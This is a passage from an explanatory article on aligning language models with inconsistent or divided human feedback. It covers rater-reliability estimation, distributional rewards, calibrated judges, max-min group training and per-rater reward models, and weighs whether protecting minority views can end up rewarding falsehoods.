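Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, estimating reliability separately for each of its 227 raters. They then used AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. A Llama model's length-adjusted win rate was 41.1% with the method, compared with 36.7% with ordinary DPO. A Mistral model's was 31.8%, compared with 28.8%. Most raters ended up with high reliability estimates, but some had much lower ones regardless of the starting value.

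The researchers describe the low-scoring raters as noisy, but their analysis does not show how many of these raters were domain experts, whom MultiPref includes alongside crowdworkers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which estimated reliability on the same dataset using a different method, attributes most of its very low scores to raters who had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

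RE-PO does catch some obvious mistakes. In another dataset, a prompt asked for only a number classifying a text about a film. The "preferred" answer gave the right number followed by a series of unrelated problems, while the rejected one gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated that this label had about a 4% chance of being correct. In a controlled test, the method's reliability estimates also closely tracked the amount of random noise the researchers had added. But random noise resembles carelessness rather than a shared misconception. Cao and colleagues warn that the method could become confident in wrong labels if the model starts out badly misaligned.

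Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use a related method for questions with a fixed set of K possible labels. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(rater gives label y) = β × P(model gives label y) + (1 − β) / K

REALM trains the language model while estimating each rater's expertise, β. Labels from a rater whose β is near zero have almost no effect. On three crowdsourced datasets, REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. For these datasets, the researchers had kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the answer key, to create a wide range of expertise. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, it brought no clear benefit.

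Another simulation had one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. Models trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's algorithm scored between 19% and 35% on five sets of questions, worse than models trained on all the raw labels. Models trained with REALM scored between 39% and 65%.

REALM stayed ahead even when the unreliable raters' errors tended to fall on the same wrong option, the next one in the list. But a model's existing knowledge provides little basis for favoring an option because of its place in a list. That knowledge may make a common misconception seem plausible, so errors based on one would be a harder test.

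The method is also weaker when there are only two options, as in most preference comparisons. On one two-option dataset, it estimated the reliable rater's expertise at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. If each rater has a single β, the pharmacist's poor judgments of code would also lower her weight on drug questions. REALM can estimate expertise separately for each task if the developer has already sorted the questions by task.

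### Learning the spread of opinion

Reliability methods assume that each comparison has one right answer. That makes little sense for the comic sketch, where the shopkeeper's son isn't making an error when he dislikes the accent joke. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

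P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Learning the spread offers protection only if the developer uses it, for example by penalizing answers that divide people. If the accent joke has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and the other version has 0.8 and 0.5, the joke has the higher mean, but subtracting one standard deviation gives −1.0 for the joke and 0.3 for the other version. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied a penalty of this kind to Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. The penalty made the reward model much less likely to favor harmful answers to jailbreak prompts.

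The choices alone don't determine how large the spread is, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses this by adding coarse labels for the quality of individual answers. Even an accurate spread wouldn't show why raters disagree, since disagreement caused by ignorance about ibuprofen can look the same as disagreement over taste.

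LLM judges can learn to predict the division of opinion too. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability p that a member of a population would prefer answer B. They then drew one vote, y, which was 1 for B and 0 for A, and gave the judge a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

If 70% of people prefer B, a judge that predicts 70% scores 0.79 on average, while one that predicts 100% scores 0.70. The judge can therefore learn how opinion is split even if only one randomly chosen person votes on each comparison.

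For the same number of votes, training on 50,000 prompts with one vote each worked better than training on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, although the training methods also differed. Before training, the best mean squared error for Google's Gemma-2-9B was 0.107, and rescaling its confidence alone reduced this to 0.084. Training with one vote per prompt reduced the error to 0.076, compared with 0.097 for ten votes per prompt. An error of 0.076 still corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, though some of that is noise in the ten-vote targets.

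The experiment simulated its population with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. In a test with human ratings, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test did not measure whether the judge could predict how people's opinions divide. The researchers report that training did not harm performance on questions with one right answer, but they compared the trained judge with other models, not with Gemma before training.

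### Training for the worst-off group

Because a single reward cannot fit groups that disagree, Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward for each group and then train one language model to maximize

the lowest group's average reward − β × drift from the original model

If the developer doesn't know which group each rater belongs to, the method first sorts the raters into groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats. Then, at every step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

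Suppose the accent joke scores 10 with most people and 0 with immigrant families, while another joke scores 7 and 6 with the same groups. If immigrant families are 20% of the public, the accent joke has the higher average, 8.0 to 6.8. Max-min training selects the other joke because its lowest score is 6, compared with 0 for the accent joke.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried the method on movie reviews, with a simulated majority of 80% that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min model wrote positive, short ones. In a separate test with 60 simulated users, split evenly between two groups, the method had put every user in the correct group by the fourth round. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* also learned separate rewards for different kinds of preference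 in a controlled experiment, which narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

Comparing rewards across groups is harder than the example suggests, because the Bradley–Terry model determines only differences between scores. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores would fit that group's choices equally well but could make another group look worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rewards take a restricted mathematical form.

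Max-min training can also make a model much worse for most users in return for a tiny gain for the worst-off group. *APPA* (2026) instead adjusts each group's weight during training based on how well the model has served that group so far. In most of the paper's tests, this improved results both for the worst-off group and on average.

### When the minority is small

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the movie-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max-min training needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the groups near parity. The weakness is that each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from a minority, its reward model has only 100 examples, and its statistical error is roughly ten times what it would be with all 10,000.

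Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, first learns from everyone which features of an answer people care about, and then learns how much weight each group gives to each feature:

group's reward = shared features × group's weights

The researchers tested this on movie reviews and on grade-school mathematics. In the mathematics task, the simulated majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions, but both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. A model trained on the groups' true rewards would score 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

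| Minority's share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, ordinary max-min training did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because there was then enough data to learn that group's preferences directly.

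The 20% figure comes from one simulated task, so developers shouldn't treat it as a general threshold. The researchers' theory depends on how many comparisons a group supplies, and 1% of a million is still 10,000. Sharing features would also help less when only the minority notices something. If lay raters never respond to drug interactions, the reward model can learn to value a warning about them only from the pharmacists' comparisons.

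*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds a separate reward model for each country's raters and drops the comparisons on which they agree with a global model, so that training focuses on what is distinctive about the country. But to keep the new model from becoming too one-sided, the method also gives less weight to the largest disagreements, which may weaken some of the views it is meant to preserve.

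### Predicting each rater

A developer can avoid sorting people into groups by giving the reward model the rater's identity:

P(rater i prefers A) = σ(r(A, i) − r(B, i))

One common design processes the text in shared layers and has a separate output for each rater. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites research in which models of individual raters recovered minority perspectives that a majority vote had discarded. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe an extension called jury learning, in which the developer chooses a panel of raters and the model predicts how they would judge a new item. The panel could consist of pharmacists for the ibuprofen question and include several people from immigrant families for the comic sketch.

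These predictions are least accurate for the people whom a vote would leave out. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of texts that people had rated for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. They measured each rater's disagreement by how often other raters gave the same text a different rating. The algorithms' normalized squared error was 0.025 higher for each additional standard deviation of disagreement. On a 100-point scale, that adds 250 to the squared error, enough to turn a typical miss of 20 points into one of about 25.

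The researchers also expected larger errors for people who supplied fewer ratings, but found no significant effect. Extra ratings from a dissenter might still help, because the study compared different people and never added or removed anyone's data.

The algorithms may predict unusual opinions poorly, but the high error for dissenters could also come from raters who click at random. These raters often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their clicks. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask raters to judge some texts twice and check whether the error remains high for dissenters who answer consistently.

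### Does protecting minorities reward falsehood?

Max-min training cannot distinguish an unpopular value from a false belief. For example, a small group of raters might be convinced that antibiotics cure colds. The scores below show how they and everyone else might rate four answers.

| Answer | Score from the group | Score from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics cure colds | 8 | 2 |
| Antibiotics help some people with colds | 5 | 5 |
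| Antibiotics don't work on colds | 1 | 8 |
| Antibiotics don't work on colds, with an explanation and advice on relieving symptoms | 3 | 8 |

Max-min training picks the second answer, whose lowest score is 5. That answer is a compromise between the groups but is misleading. If the developer first removes the answers that fail a factual check, max-min training picks the fourth answer instead. The group then influences only how the model explains the facts, not what it presents as true.

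In Coyne's terms, raters on a factual question supply evidence, which the developer can test. Reliability weighting suits these questions, as long as the developer uses checked answers to decide who is reliable. Max-min training suits disputes over values, where the developer wants to protect people whom the majority would always outvote. In such disputes, reliability weighting would mark the shopkeeper's son as a poor rater for disliking a joke that most people enjoy.

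Distributional rewards and calibrated judges suit disputes over values too, and on factual questions they can flag contested answers for an expert to check. Rater-conditioned models can serve either purpose, depending on whose predicted judgments the developer uses. They also suit professional disputes, such as the psychiatrists' disagreement over disclaimers, because a developer can predict each school's judgments separately instead of averaging them together.

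Raters could exploit some of these methods. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even ordinary preference learning can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Max-min training would probably strengthen that incentive, because a group that seems dissatisfied with every answer gets more influence over the model.

Developers can also mistake a correction for a difference in values. If a rater who knows African American English votes "not toxic" on text that other raters misread, developers who make this mistake may average that vote with the others and lose the correction.
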